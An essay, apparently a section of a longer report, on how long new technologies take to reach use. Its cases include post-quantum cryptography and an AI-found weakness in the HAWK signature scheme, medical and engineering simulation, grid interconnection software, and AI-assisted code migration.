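TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web connections. Engineers finished version 1.3 in August 2018, and by the third quarter of 2026 it protected about 94% of web traffic at Cloudflare, according to TechnologyChecker. That figure includes traffic carried over QUIC, a newer protocol with TLS 1.3 built in.

A connection can use a new protocol version only if both the browser and the server support it. If half of browsers and half of servers do, and they pair up at random, only a quarter of connections can use it. But a few companies control a large share of both. Google makes the Chrome browser and runs some of the busiest websites. Cloudflare can upgrade millions of sites without their owners doing anything, and modern browsers update themselves.

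Upgrading early also carries little risk. When they connect, the browser and server select the newest version that both support, so a new browser can still reach an old website. TLS 1.3 connects faster too, so companies benefit immediately.

During trials, some old office security devices blocked the new protocol because they didn't recognise its opening messages. Nobody could update all of these devices, so the designers made the messages look like those of TLS 1.2. A science-only AI could solve this kind of uptake problem, because the solution was a technical change that didn't require persuading the devices' owners.

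### The move to post-quantum cryptography

A large quantum computer could break much of the cryptography that protects the internet today. *Post-quantum cryptography* uses mathematical problems that should be hard for both quantum and ordinary computers. The internet needs it for encryption, which keeps messages secret, and for digital signatures, which prove who sent them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for proposals for new cryptographic standards in December 2016. It received 82, accepted 69 for the first round, and had reduced them to 15 by 2020 (Regenscheid, 2023, *Update on the NIST standardization of Additional Signature Schemes*). It announced its first choices in 2022 and published the standards in August 2024. NIST spent most of those years letting cryptographers try to break the proposals.

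Post-quantum encryption has spread quickly since then. Cloudflare switched it on in October 2022, before the standards were final, and most of the later growth came from browser updates, according to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*. By late 2025 it protected 52% of human web traffic, according to Cloudflare. By mid-2026 it protected over two-thirds of browser traffic, Cloudflare's Sharon Goldberg and Vincent Voci report in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*.

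Agreeing on a single method that combines old and new encryption helped web engineers with their migration. Makers of equipment for IPsec, a protocol that links private networks, instead created their own incompatible methods, which Goldberg and Voci say delayed the IPsec migration by years.

The move to post-quantum signatures has barely begun. A signature in the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main new standard, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current one, and the extra data can slow short connections. Websites prove their identity with certificates, so the companies that issue certificates, the public logs that record them, and the browsers and servers that check them all have to change. Cloudflare's Bas Westerbaan expects the work to take "years, not months" because of these dependencies and the outside suppliers involved, according to ADMIN's *Cloudflare Resets Post-Quantum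 Roadmap to 2029* (2026).

Companies also have less immediate reason to change signatures than encryption. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption, so encryption has to change early. Forging a signature requires such a computer, which nobody has yet.

A June 2026 US executive order requires agencies to move the government's most sensitive systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. National security systems have their own timetable. The order also calls for a rule requiring many contractors to comply by the end of 2030 (Federal Register (2026)). Earlier guidance would have allowed the old cryptography until 2035. Cloudflare aims to finish its own switch in 2029.

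Government testing could slow this down. Agencies need evidence that the cryptography in a product works correctly, and the validation programme that provides it was designed for a time when cryptography rarely changed. The order directs NIST to speed up the programme. Some older equipment may never get an update, but owners can route its traffic through a newer device that adds post-quantum encryption.

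The order doesn't define when a system has made the transition. A server that supports the new encryption but still accepts the old kind may let an attacker force a connection to use the old kind. Attackers exploited weaknesses in SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS, in a similar way after 2014, because many servers still accepted it for visitors with old software. Server operators took years to turn it off across the internet.

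### HAWK: a flaw found in time

AI can also make a technology take longer to reach use. HAWK was a post-quantum signature scheme whose main attraction was its small size. A public key and a signature together take about 1,600 bytes at its smaller proposed setting, compared with about 3,700 for ML-DSA. NIST had asked for additional signature schemes in 2022, and in May 2026 it chose HAWK as one of nine for the third round of evaluation. *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes a NIST message warning that a primary challenge would be to better understand HAWK's relatively new security assumptions.

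To find HAWK's secret key, an attacker has to work out how one lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, has been transformed into another. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could reduce this to a problem of about half the size, but they didn't find a symmetry that worked against HAWK.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, found a weakness in the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattices, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). For a small practice version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. A 96-core server can now find a key for that version in under four hours.

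The versions of the HAWK signature scheme meant for real use remained impractical to break after Anthropic's attack. However, the estimated number of operations needed to break the smaller one fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, according to The Hacker News (2026). Restoring the original security would mean roughly doubling HAWK's parameters, which would bring the combined size of a key and signature to about 3,700 bytes, the same as ML-DSA. HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July, a day after Anthropic published the attack.

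If the designers repair HAWK, it will probably need years of new review. Finding the flaw later would have been worse, because manufacturers might have built the scheme into devices that are hard to update. Eight other candidates are still in the competition and ML-DSA is already a standard, so the withdrawal probably won't delay the wider migration. People might have found the flaw soon without AI, because van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing, according to Leiden University (2026).

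More discoveries like this could pile up waiting to be checked. Anthropic could confirm the HAWK attack by running it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the same model's improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, was right. The model had found the idea in about a week.

### Years and shares by stage

In the table, the timeline for IPv6 starts in late 1993, when internet engineers set up a group to choose a successor to IPv4. The timeline for Python 3 starts with its first formal plan in April 2006, and the one for post-quantum encryption starts with NIST's call for proposals in December 2016.

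| Stage | IPv6, years | Share | Python 3, years | Share | Post-quantum encryption on the web, years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5, including standards work | 15% | 1.4 | 12% | 0.9 | 10% |
| Testing | Part of design | – | 1.3 | 11% | 4.9, mostly public review | 54% |
| Approval | Part of design | – | None | – | Alongside testing and uptake | – |
| Scale-up | None | – | None | – | None | – |
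| Uptake | 27.3, to 50% of Google's users | 85% | 9, to 75% of survey respondents | 77% | 3.2, to 52% of human web traffic at Cloudflare | 36% |
| Total | 32.3 | 100% | 11.7 | 100% | 9 | 100% |

The totals aren't strictly comparable because the levels of uptake differ, and the post-quantum column leaves out decades of earlier mathematics. Designing the technologies instantly would have saved at most five of the 32 years for IPv6 and about one of the nine for post-quantum encryption. The signature migration is too recent to include. If American agencies meet their 2031 deadline, they will have finished it more than seven years after the standard was published.

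## Simulation in place of physical tests

Simulation can save testing time by replacing a test, by reducing the number of prototypes or patients a test needs, or by helping engineers choose which design to test. Choosing better designs leaves each test as long as before but reduces the number of failed rounds. A simulation used only for choosing can be wrong fairly often, because the test will catch a bad design, but one that replaces the test needs much stronger evidence that it is accurate.

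### When to trust a simulation

Suppose a maker of child car seats wants to calculate how far a dummy's head moves in a crash rather than measure it by crashing a prototype. It first has to show that its program solves the equations correctly, a step called *verification*. The program divides the seat into small elements, and in many methods halving their size cuts the error to a quarter. Say the calculated movement is 550 millimetres at first, 512.5 when the elements are halved in size and 503.1 when they are halved again. The changes are 37.5 and 9.4 millimetres. The second is about a quarter of the first, as expected, and the results are approaching 500.

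The equations may still describe the foam wrongly. In *validation*, the maker compares predictions with real crashes, preferably ones it didn't use to build the model. If engineers adjusted the foam's stiffness until the model matched ten crashes, matching those ten is little evidence that it can predict others.

The new case also has to lie within the range already checked. A model that works for children of 9 to 18 kilograms may fail at 25 kilograms, because a heavier child could squash the foam flat, making it much stiffer.

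Regulators also consider what happens if the model is wrong. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an international guideline for drugs, adopted in January 2026. A company has to state the question it is using the model to answer, the model's exact role (its *context of use*), how much the decision depends on the model and the consequences of a mistake. Riskier uses need stronger evidence. Even among the five studies that Balmus and colleagues picked as closest to the guideline, four never defined a context of use.

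### The diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose every few minutes and uses an algorithm to set how much insulin its pump delivers. Too much insulin can be fatal, so in 2006 regulators required tests in animals such as dogs or pigs before any human trial.

Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator to replace those tests. According to *In silico assessment of biomedical products* (Viceconti, Cobelli and colleagues, 2017), they had some luck because an unrelated study of ageing had given 204 people without diabetes a meal with chemical tracers. The tracers showed how quickly sugar entered the blood and how quickly the body made and used it. Ordinary blood measurements would not have been enough to build the model. The team adapted the model to type 1 diabetes, using 13 differential equations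 and 35 parameters, and varied the parameters to create 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children. It then compared the results with separate data from real patients.

The FDA accepted the simulator in January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of these algorithms. In April it allowed a human trial based on simulation alone. Skipping animal trials cut development from several years to six months, according to the University of Virginia (2008). *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (Kovatchev, 2018) reported that nobody had used animal experiments to design such an algorithm since 2008.

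According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the simulator's 2008 and 2013 versions gave the same glucose curve for a meal at breakfast as at dinner, although the body's response to insulin changes during the day. Human trials still followed, so patients didn't depend on the simulator alone. In 2016, eight years after approving the simulator, the FDA approved the first commercial system that adjusted insulin automatically.

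This was also an unusually good case for simulation. Doctors had used insulin for decades, glucose is easy to measure, and a dangerous dose shows its effect within hours. A new drug for dementia has none of these advantages.

### Virtual mammograms

In a project called VICTRE, FDA researchers tested whether a simulation could have replaced a human trial comparing ordinary mammograms, which are flat X-ray images, with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. They generated 2,986 virtual patients, inserted tumours into about two-thirds of them, calculated the path of the X-rays and had 30 computer programs read the images (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*).

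The table gives the advantage of tomosynthesis in each trial. The score is the chance that a reader finds an image with a lesion more suspicious than one without, so an advantage of 0.05 means that this chance is five percentage points higher with tomosynthesis.

| Type of lesion | Human trial | VICTRE |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.043 | +0.059 |
| Masses | +0.065 | +0.090 |
| Calcifications (tiny specks of calcium) | −0.047 | +0.027 |

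Badano and colleagues conclude that the FDA would probably have reached the same decision from the simulation. The overall results agree, but those for calcifications point in opposite directions, and the gap of 0.074 is about 2.3 times its standard error. Virtual patients stay still, which may make small calcifications look sharper. *In silico imaging clinical trials* reports that the programs were also given each lesion's shape and location in advance, whereas a radiologist has to search for the lesion.

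VICTRE took 1.75 years, compared with about four for the human trial, and used about a third of the resources. Its main computation took only two weeks, so most of the 1.75 years seems to have gone into building and checking the models, work that a capable AI could speed up.

The human trial had finished before VICTRE began. Predicting a result before it is known would be a harder test, and Balmus and colleagues describe such a prediction. Researchers simulated 204,691 patients and predicted that inclisiran, a cholesterol drug, would cut the five-year risk of major heart problems and strokes by 25.2%. Trials in real patients are under way.

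### Digital twins and smaller trials

Drug companies can also use predictions to run smaller trials. A model trained on placebo patients from old trials forecasts how each new participant would do on a placebo. Companies call this forecast a digital twin, although it usually isn't updated as the patient changes. Under the stricter definition, which requires such updates, Balmus and colleagues know of no simulated trial that has used a full digital twin.

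The trial still assigns some patients to a placebo at random. The forecasts explain part of the variation between patients, which makes the drug's effect easier to see. If r is the correlation between forecast and outcome, the number of patients needed becomes

new n = old n × (1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number of patients needed by a quarter. The drug company AbbVie and the start-up Unlearn reanalysed an Alzheimer's trial and found correlations that implied a reduction of about 9 to 15%. If the treated group stayed the same size, the placebo group could shrink by 17 to 26%. Needing 15% fewer patients would shorten a typical 16-month recruitment by about two and a half months, but it would not shorten the follow-up.

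The European Medicines Agency endorsed Unlearn's method in 2022 for Phase 2 and 3 trials that measure outcomes on a continuous scale. FDA guidance from 2023 also allows companies to adjust trial results for patients' expected outcomes. Using forecasts for this adjustment is fairly safe because a poor forecast merely fails to reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Replacing the whole placebo group with forecasts would be riskier. Suppose untreated patients are forecast to lose six points on a memory test, but better general care has reduced the loss to four. A useless drug would then seem to prevent two points of loss.

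### Phasing down animal tests

The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, published in April 2025, aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. The plan starts with monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs made from immune proteins. The alternatives include computer models and "organs-on-chips", small devices lined with living human cells. Tests on these chips are still physical, but they may be faster than animal studies and closer to human biology.

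The antibody TGN1412 shows that animal tests can miss serious dangers to people. Monkeys tolerated doses up to 500 times the planned human dose, but in 2006 the drug caused organ failure in human volunteers. Tests on human blood cells can now detect this kind of reaction. The overall failure rate of drugs is weak evidence against animal tests. The FDA points out that over 90% of drugs that look safe in animals never win approval, but many of those drugs fail for lack of benefit, and the figure leaves out dangerous compounds that animal tests stopped.

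For some questions, simulation is already more accurate than animal tests. Balmus and colleagues describe a model of 1,213 virtual heart cells that predicted which of 62 compounds could cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The model was right 89% of the time, compared with 75% for experiments on rabbit hearts.

By late 2026 the FDA had changed its rules on animal testing more than the evidence it requires. Draft guidance from December 2025 lets many antibody developers replace six-month primate studies with three-month ones and a broader risk assessment. In March 2026 the agency published draft principles for validating alternatives. A rule issued in September replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. According to the FDA (2026), the rule neither bans animal studies nor changes the evidence required.

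The FDA's progress report, *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), rates all eight of its goals as achieved or exceeded, including a database of toxic effects for which only the foundation exists. The report acknowledges that validated alternatives exist for skin allergies and some DNA-damaging impurities but not for long-term toxicity or harm to a developing fetus. Outside experts also expect that expanding the programme and getting other countries to agree will be difficult, according to RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*.

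Shortening primate studies by three months may not bring a drug to patients three months sooner, because companies often run the longer animal studies during early human trials.

### Certification by analysis

American aviation rules let a manufacturer show some flight characteristics by calculation if the calculation is based on test results and is as accurate as those results. For an aircraft's structure, the manufacturer may rely on analysis alone only if experience has shown the method to be reliable.

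Manufacturers often use analysis to extend a test result to similar designs. An airline seat has to protect a dummy in a sudden stop at 16 times the force of gravity. Once a manufacturer has crash-tested one seat and shown that its model matches the result, the FAA may accept calculations instead of another test for a version with a different armrest.

Analysis can also replace a repeat test. In February 2006 the wing of an Airbus A380 broke at 1.45 times the greatest expected load, just short of the required 1.5. Airbus strengthened the wing but didn't have to break another, because it could use its model, checked against measurements from the broken one, to show that the new version would pass.

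Regulators are more cautious about conditions that are hard to calculate. When an aircraft's nose points up too steeply, the smooth airflow over the wing breaks into eddies and the wing loses lift. Small errors in calculating this airflow can change the result a lot, so manufacturers still test these conditions in flight.

### The T-7A trainer

Boeing and the Swedish company Saab designed the T-7A, a training jet for the US Air Force, in detailed computer models. Boeing said the parts fitted together so well that assembly took 80% fewer hours. The first prototype flew about three years after design began, but the aircraft then fell behind schedule.

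| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | The first prototype flew |
| September 2018 | The Air Force chose the aircraft and planned to have it in service in 2024 |
| 2021 | Engineers were correcting "wing rock", a side-to-side rolling at steep nose-up angles; tests of the ejection system found a risk of injury |
| 2023 | The first Air Force test aircraft flew in June; the planned service date slipped to 2027 |
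| December 2025 | The first aircraft reached a training base in Texas |

Wing rock comes from a kind of broken airflow that is hard to calculate. Boeing corrected it with new flight software, but a better simulation might have predicted it before the first flight.

The ejection system caused a longer delay. The Air Force wanted the T-7A to suit a wider range of body sizes than its old trainer, including many more women. This range went beyond what earlier ejection seats had covered. When engineers fired dummies from a cockpit on a rocket sled, they found risks of concussion and of dangerous forces when the parachute opened. Simulating an ejection requires good data on how lighter people's heads and necks respond, and such data is scarce.

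Shortages of parts and the pandemic also contributed. Digital design seems to have shortened assembly and the time to first flight, but not the time needed to prove that pilots could escape safely.

### Nuclear weapons without explosions

The United States stopped full nuclear tests in September 1992, after carrying out 1,054. Its weapons laboratories then had to judge without such tests whether ageing warheads would still work. Their programme, called *stockpile stewardship*, combines some of the world's fastest supercomputers with laboratory experiments and inspections of dismantled warheads.

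The laboratories compare a safety margin with the uncertainty in their calculations:

Confidence ratio = margin/uncertainty

Suppose the first stage of a warhead must release at least 5 units of energy to ignite the second, and the model predicts 8, a margin of 3. If the prediction could be wrong by 1.5, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2 and the warhead should work. If a new part raises the uncertainty to 4, the ratio falls below 1 and the laboratory can no longer be confident that the warhead will work, so designers have a strong reason to stay close to designs tested in earlier explosions.

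Even for a familiar design, a model can leave out something important because nobody knows it matters. When the United States resumed making Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead, the new batches didn't work properly. Engineers eventually found that modern purification removed an impurity that the old process had depended on without anyone knowing it.

The laboratories' codes also mispredicted a new kind of experiment. The National Ignition Facility in California uses lasers to crush a pellet of hydrogen until it fuses. Simulations suggested that the fuel would ignite in a campaign that ended in 2012, but it did not ignite until December 2022. Researchers had excellent computers and decades of test data, but the pellets behaved differently from the models, and correcting the design took ten more years of shots.

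### Would stronger AI be enough?

AI should help most where scientists know the equations but solving them takes too much computation. For example, the computation needed to simulate every eddy in an airflow grows roughly with the cube of the Reynolds number, which rises with size and speed. Simulating a wing ten times larger at the same speed takes about 1,000 times as much computation. A better algorithm, or an AI model trained on a few detailed simulations, could make some of these calculations practical.

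Chemistry has already benefited from faster simulation. In 2025 Meta and its partners released over 100 million quantum calculations of molecules, which had taken about six billion processor-hours. AI models trained on such data can give similar answers about 10,000 times faster, but they also reproduce any errors in the original calculations. In 2023 Google DeepMind predicted that about 380,000 new crystals would be stable, but the prediction doesn't show that a factory can make them or that they will last in use.

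Published gains in speed may be overstated. In 2024 Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim examined 76 papers in which machine learning beat standard methods for fluids and related problems. Of these, 60 compared machine learning with a weak standard method.

Weather forecasting shows what AI can do with plenty of measurements. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on 39 years of weather records, produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and in 2023 beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures compared. But in 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that the physics-based model still did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. AI models tended to underestimate events beyond anything in their training data. A new product may also need testing under conditions beyond those in the training data.

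Biology has had less suitable data. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested AI models on predicting how cells respond when their genes are altered. None did better than very simple methods, such as adding up the effects of each change. Newer models may do better, partly because laboratories are now collecting far more data. One 2025 collection covers 100 million cancer cells exposed to more than 1,000 drugs. Collecting such data still requires physical experiments, and those experiments don't show what happens in a whole person after five years.

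Reasoning can reduce the data needed. An AI that worked out why a drug damages the liver might need far fewer examples than one that only looked for patterns. It could also choose the experiments that best distinguish two explanations. But it couldn't deduce an unmeasured property of a lighter pilot's neck, or an impurity that nobody had recorded.

Showing that the simulation works would also take time. The reader who answered Teslo's essay on clinical trials imagined an AI that predicts human results with 99% certainty. Regulators would need about 300 correct predictions, with no mistakes, to be 95% confident that a simulator was at least that accurate. One that was right only 99% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting 298 predictions in a row right (0.99²⁹⁸ = 0.05). The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, which means roughly 86 enter Phase 3 each year at the success rates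 in the health department's data. Collecting 300 results would therefore take about three and a half years, plus the length of the trials.

Old trials could provide some of the evidence sooner, but the training data of an AI trained on the scientific literature may already include their results. Unpublished trials would make a fairer test, if companies agreed to share them. Regulators would also have to check a simulator's accuracy separately on drugs with new mechanisms, because it could do well on familiar drugs and fail on those.

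Simulated trials also leave out missed doses, dosing errors and unexpected combinations of medicines, as Balmus and colleagues point out. A science-only AI could calculate what a missed dose does to the body, but it would need data from real patients to estimate how often they miss one.

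## Which later stages are technical work

Much of the work after design is already done on computers or on paper. Statisticians calculate how many patients a trial needs, engineers check whether a solar farm would overload a power line, and programmers rewrite old code for new systems. A science-only AI could do some of this work, but it would save time only where the analysis was the slow part.

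### Three questions for sorting tasks

Three questions help to sort any task:

- *Information:* can someone do it with information alone?
- *Waiting:* must it wait for matter, living things or a calendar?
- *People:* does it require understanding people, persuading them or getting their authorisation?

A science-only AI can do a task quickly if the answers are yes, no and no. The questions about information and waiting are separate because a task can consist entirely of analysis and still have to wait. For example, a computer may need only minutes to calculate a trial's final statistics, but it can't start until after the last patient's last visit.

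| Task and stage | Information alone? | Waiting? | People? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial protocol and statistics (testing) | Yes | Final analysis waits for patients | Ethics committee approves; patients may drop out | Mostly technical |
| Biomarker discovery (testing) | Yes, if samples and records exist | New markers need years of follow-up | Data owners must share | Technical once the data exist |
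| Patient recruitment (testing) | Only the search of records | Patients must fall ill or come to a clinic | Each patient must consent | Mostly human |
| Safety dossier (approval) | Yes, once the tests are complete | Only for missing tests | A reviewer must accept it | Technical, with a doubtful part |
| Grid power-flow study (approval) | Yes | No | Line owners check it; developers act on it | Technical |
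| Land negotiation (approval) | Only maps and surveys | Little | Owners must agree | Human |
| Process control (scale-up) | Yes, with good sensors | The plant has to run | Operators must let the software act | Mostly technical |
| Yield diagnosis (scale-up) | Yes, for the first diagnosis | New wafers must confirm it | Little | Technical but slow to confirm |
| Construction planning (scale-up) | Yes | The plan doesn't, but building does | Contractors and officials must accept it | Mostly technical |
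| Code migration (uptake) | Yes | Tests and gradual release | Owners of the code review changes | Mostly technical |
| Retraining of users (uptake) | Only the manual | Practice takes time | Users have to learn and want to | Human |

Biomarker discovery can look faster than it is because years of waiting can come before the analysis. In 2024 Yu Guo and colleagues searched blood samples from 52,645 British volunteers for proteins that predict dementia. They measured 1,463 proteins and compared people who developed dementia in the 14 years or so after giving blood with those who didn't. An AI could repeat the comparison overnight, but only because someone had frozen the blood years earlier. Before a protein that predicts dementia can serve as a surrogate endpoint, researchers need trials showing that a drug that changes the protein also prevents the disease, which means another long wait.

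Planning can shorten a project even when AI can't speed up its individual steps. Suppose a factory needs four months for its foundations, nine for delivery of its steel frame and five to put the frame up. If the builder orders the steel when the foundations are ready, the work takes 18 months. Ordering it on the first day cuts the total to 14, though someone has to approve the payment earlier.

### Grid studies in the Midwest, the plains and PJM

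Grid connection studies provide some of the best measurements because operators publish their schedules. At MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, engineers used to assemble the computer model of the grid by hand. They then calculated which lines would overload, chose upgrades, added them to the model and repeated these steps until no overloads remained. MISO now uses SUGAR, a program from the start-up Pearl Street, for this work in the first of its three study phases. SUGAR chooses upgrades using written rules, which MISO first had to draw up with comments from developers and others.

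In March 2025 Rosner, a member of FERC, the federal commission that oversees the grid, wrote that such software had reproduced a nearly two-year manual study in 10 days, with largely similar results. FERC's *Docket No. ER25-1594-000* identifies the software as MISO's SUGAR. MISO explained in written answers published by ESIG (2025), an association of energy engineers, that its 600-day baseline ran from the start of the first phase to its final results and excluded restudies. SUGAR's results matched the earlier analysis 99.2% of the time, but a single mismatch can still matter a lot to a developer if it adds an expensive power line to their bill.

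Rerunning an old study is also easier than running a new one, because engineers have already found many of the errors in the data, so results from new studies are more useful. Most of the new-study results in the table come from *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*, which Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues (2026) wrote for an energy industry association. The trade publication RTO Insider reported MISO's figure for 2025. SPP, which runs the grid in the central plains, also uses SUGAR.

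| Task | Before | With software | The whole study process |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISO, first phase | Over 2 years | About 90 days for the 2023 group, 54 business days for the 2025 group | Meant to take 1 year, but has taken 3 to 4 |
| SPP, building the grid models | 12 weeks | 2 weeks | About 17 months planned for the 2024 group |
| SPP, taking in an application | 10 hours | 5 hours | As above |
| PJM, reviewing applications | No published baseline | Not yet measured | Designed to take 1 to 2 years |

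The software accounts for only part of MISO's improvement. The 2023 group was also easier to study because it was smaller. It contained 351 requests, compared with 778 in the 2022 group, partly because MISO had introduced a penalty for withdrawing and about half the projects left before the first phase.

Even so, cutting the first phase from two years to three months would shorten a process of three to four years to roughly 15 to 27 months, if the other phases stayed the same. MISO hasn't achieved this yet. It pushed back its schedule for the 2022, 2023 and 2025 groups every month from January to June 2026. In April 2025 it had no plans to use SUGAR in the later phases, which include studies of whether the grid stays stable after a fault. Pearl Street doesn't automate those studies.

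Introducing the software took time too. MISO delayed its 2023 group into 2025 while it found out whether a start-up could help, according to RTO Insider's *2023 Queue Cycle Delayed into 2025 as MISO Seeks Software Help*. The 2022 group started in March 2023, according to a MISO study report. Its first phase ended only in July 2025, about 28 months later, even though MISO credits SUGAR with finishing it (Westphal, in *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation*). Campbell and colleagues think problems in the 2022 group's study could have delayed it indefinitely without automation.

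Some developers don't trust the results. After the first phase they have to decide whether to make another payment or withdraw, and they worry that the software's cost estimates will change later. If the estimates change, more developers may withdraw late, and MISO will have to redo studies. Part of the remedy is technical, since developers can check the results themselves if MISO gives them good models. Developers will probably also need to see the early estimates prove accurate over a few complete rounds before they trust them.

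If nothing else ran alongside model building, the ten weeks SPP saved on it would shorten the process by about an eighth. SPP announced in September 2025 that it had cleared its backlog, having evaluated 1,652 projects since 2022 and signed 190 new agreements (SPP's *Southwest Power Pool reaches milestone in acceleration of generation interconnection requests* (2025)). SPP credits automation, but it had also paused its review of new applications and skipped the 2025 group.

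PJM uses AI for a narrower job, reviewing applications with HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project. HyperQ checks whether developers have proved that they control their land and points out gaps (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). PJM planned to review the applications for its first new study cycle within 91 days, so an instant review would have saved at most three months. PJM has promised to evaluate the tool's effect during that cycle, which ends in 2028 (*Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle*, 2026).

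Campbell and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that there was no strong evidence yet of faster connections. Plants that opened in 2026 had shorter waits, but this doesn't contradict that conclusion, because they applied before most of this software was in use. MISO attributes about 40% of the delays after the agreement to the companies that own the transmission lines, 18% to regulation and 11% to power contracts. Developers cancelled at least 30% of large wind and solar projects during siting between 2018 and 2023, mostly because of local opposition and zoning rules, which a faster power-flow study wouldn't have resolved.

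### Moving old code

Google has measured code migration more completely than most companies. One of its projects changed identification numbers in its advertising software from 32 bits to 64, because the shorter format could run out of numbers. Programmers had to find every place that stored or used each number, including the tests. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers carried out 39 such migrations in twelve months, using a program that found the places to change and a language model that wrote most of the new code.

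The developers submitted 595 changes containing 93,574 edits, and the model generated 74% of the changes and 69% of the edits. They estimated that the migrations took half as much time in total as earlier manual ones, but they liked the tool, and there was no control group.

*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) uses the right measure, which is time saved on the whole job, including the search for code to change, the review and the release. It defines success as saving at least half of that time. For finished migrations, the engineers compared the time mostly with historical records. For some unfinished ones, experts estimated the saving on a sample of changes and the engineers extrapolated from that.

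If the estimates are right, the whole migration took less time, not just writing the code. Part of the remaining time went to work that people still did. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, cites the Google project as an example of dividing work so that the model writes the changes while people set priorities and decide how to integrate them.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made a bolder claim in August 2024. He wrote that the company's AI tool had cut the average time to move an application to a newer version of Java from about 50 developer-days to a few hours. Amazon sells this tool and hasn't published the data behind the 50-day figure. Jassy also wrote that Amazon had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months, which is a better guide to how long a company-wide migration takes than the hours spent on one application.

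Both companies control most of the code they were changing, which gave them an advantage. The scientists who waited almost four years for Python 3 versions of their libraries couldn't update and release those libraries for everyone. AI would have helped them mainly by making the work easier for the volunteers who could.

### Finding what ruins a chip

When a wafer is finished, a tester records which chips fail. The failures often form a pattern, such as a ring near the edge after uneven etching or a line where a robot has scratched the surface. In 2015 Ming-Ju Wu and colleagues released about 811,000 of these wafer maps from real production, only about a fifth of them labelled by experts, along with software that classified maps correctly about 95% of the time. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "no pattern" would be right on the roughly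 85% of labelled maps that have none. Even with a correct label, an engineer still has to find out which of several hundred machines caused the pattern.

Machine learning can also help choose a machine's settings. In 2023 Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, held a contest to develop a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole. The process was simulated, and each experiment had an imaginary price. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Algorithms that started from scratch usually did worse because they wasted experiments on settings an engineer would have ruled out. When the best engineer ran the first experiments and an algorithm took over near the target, the cost fell by about half. The contest measured cost, not time, and covered only one of the hundreds of steps needed to make a chip.

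There is less evidence about whole factories. The World Economic Forum reported in 2020 that the memory-chip maker Micron had used AI and more sensors to bring new products to volume production twice as fast at its Singapore factory. This would mean a shorter scale-up stage and not just faster diagnosis, but the report gave no baseline in months and didn't separate the effect of AI from that of the other changes.

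### Self-driving laboratories

A *self-driving laboratory* combines robots that carry out experiments with software that chooses them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which the software records current knowledge, selects an experiment and turns it into instructions for the robots. After they run the experiment, the software analyses the results, updates its model and starts again. Only the robots' step has to be physical, so the other steps can run as fast as the computer allows.

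The *acceleration factor* measures how much better the software chooses experiments. It is the number of experiments a reference method, such as random choice, needs to reach a goal, divided by the number the software needs. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature and found a median of 6. The factor tended to be higher when the laboratory had more variables to adjust, presumably because random choice wastes more experiments in those cases.

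Software that cuts the number of samples by a factor of 6 can still take longer than random choice, because it uses each result to choose the next sample. Suppose a company wants a paint that survives a month in a weathering chamber, and finding one takes 60 samples chosen at random or 10 chosen by the software. If the chamber holds 60 samples, the company can test all the random ones at once and finish in a month. Testing the software's 10 samples one at a time takes ten months. Two batches of five would take two months, if the software can learn enough from the first batch. Software that chooses well saves the most time when experiments are short or the equipment holds only a few samples.

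The analysis can also go wrong. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California that mixes and heats powders, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. A year later Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. A major problem was the automatic reading of X-ray patterns, which show how the atoms in a sample are arranged. An expert still needed to check those readings.

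Most self-driving laboratories look for molecules and materials, so any time they save is mainly in design. They can also shorten scale-up when companies use them for process development. Even if a laboratory finds a good battery material in a week, developers still have to test whether the battery will last ten years.

### Safety dossiers and trial designs

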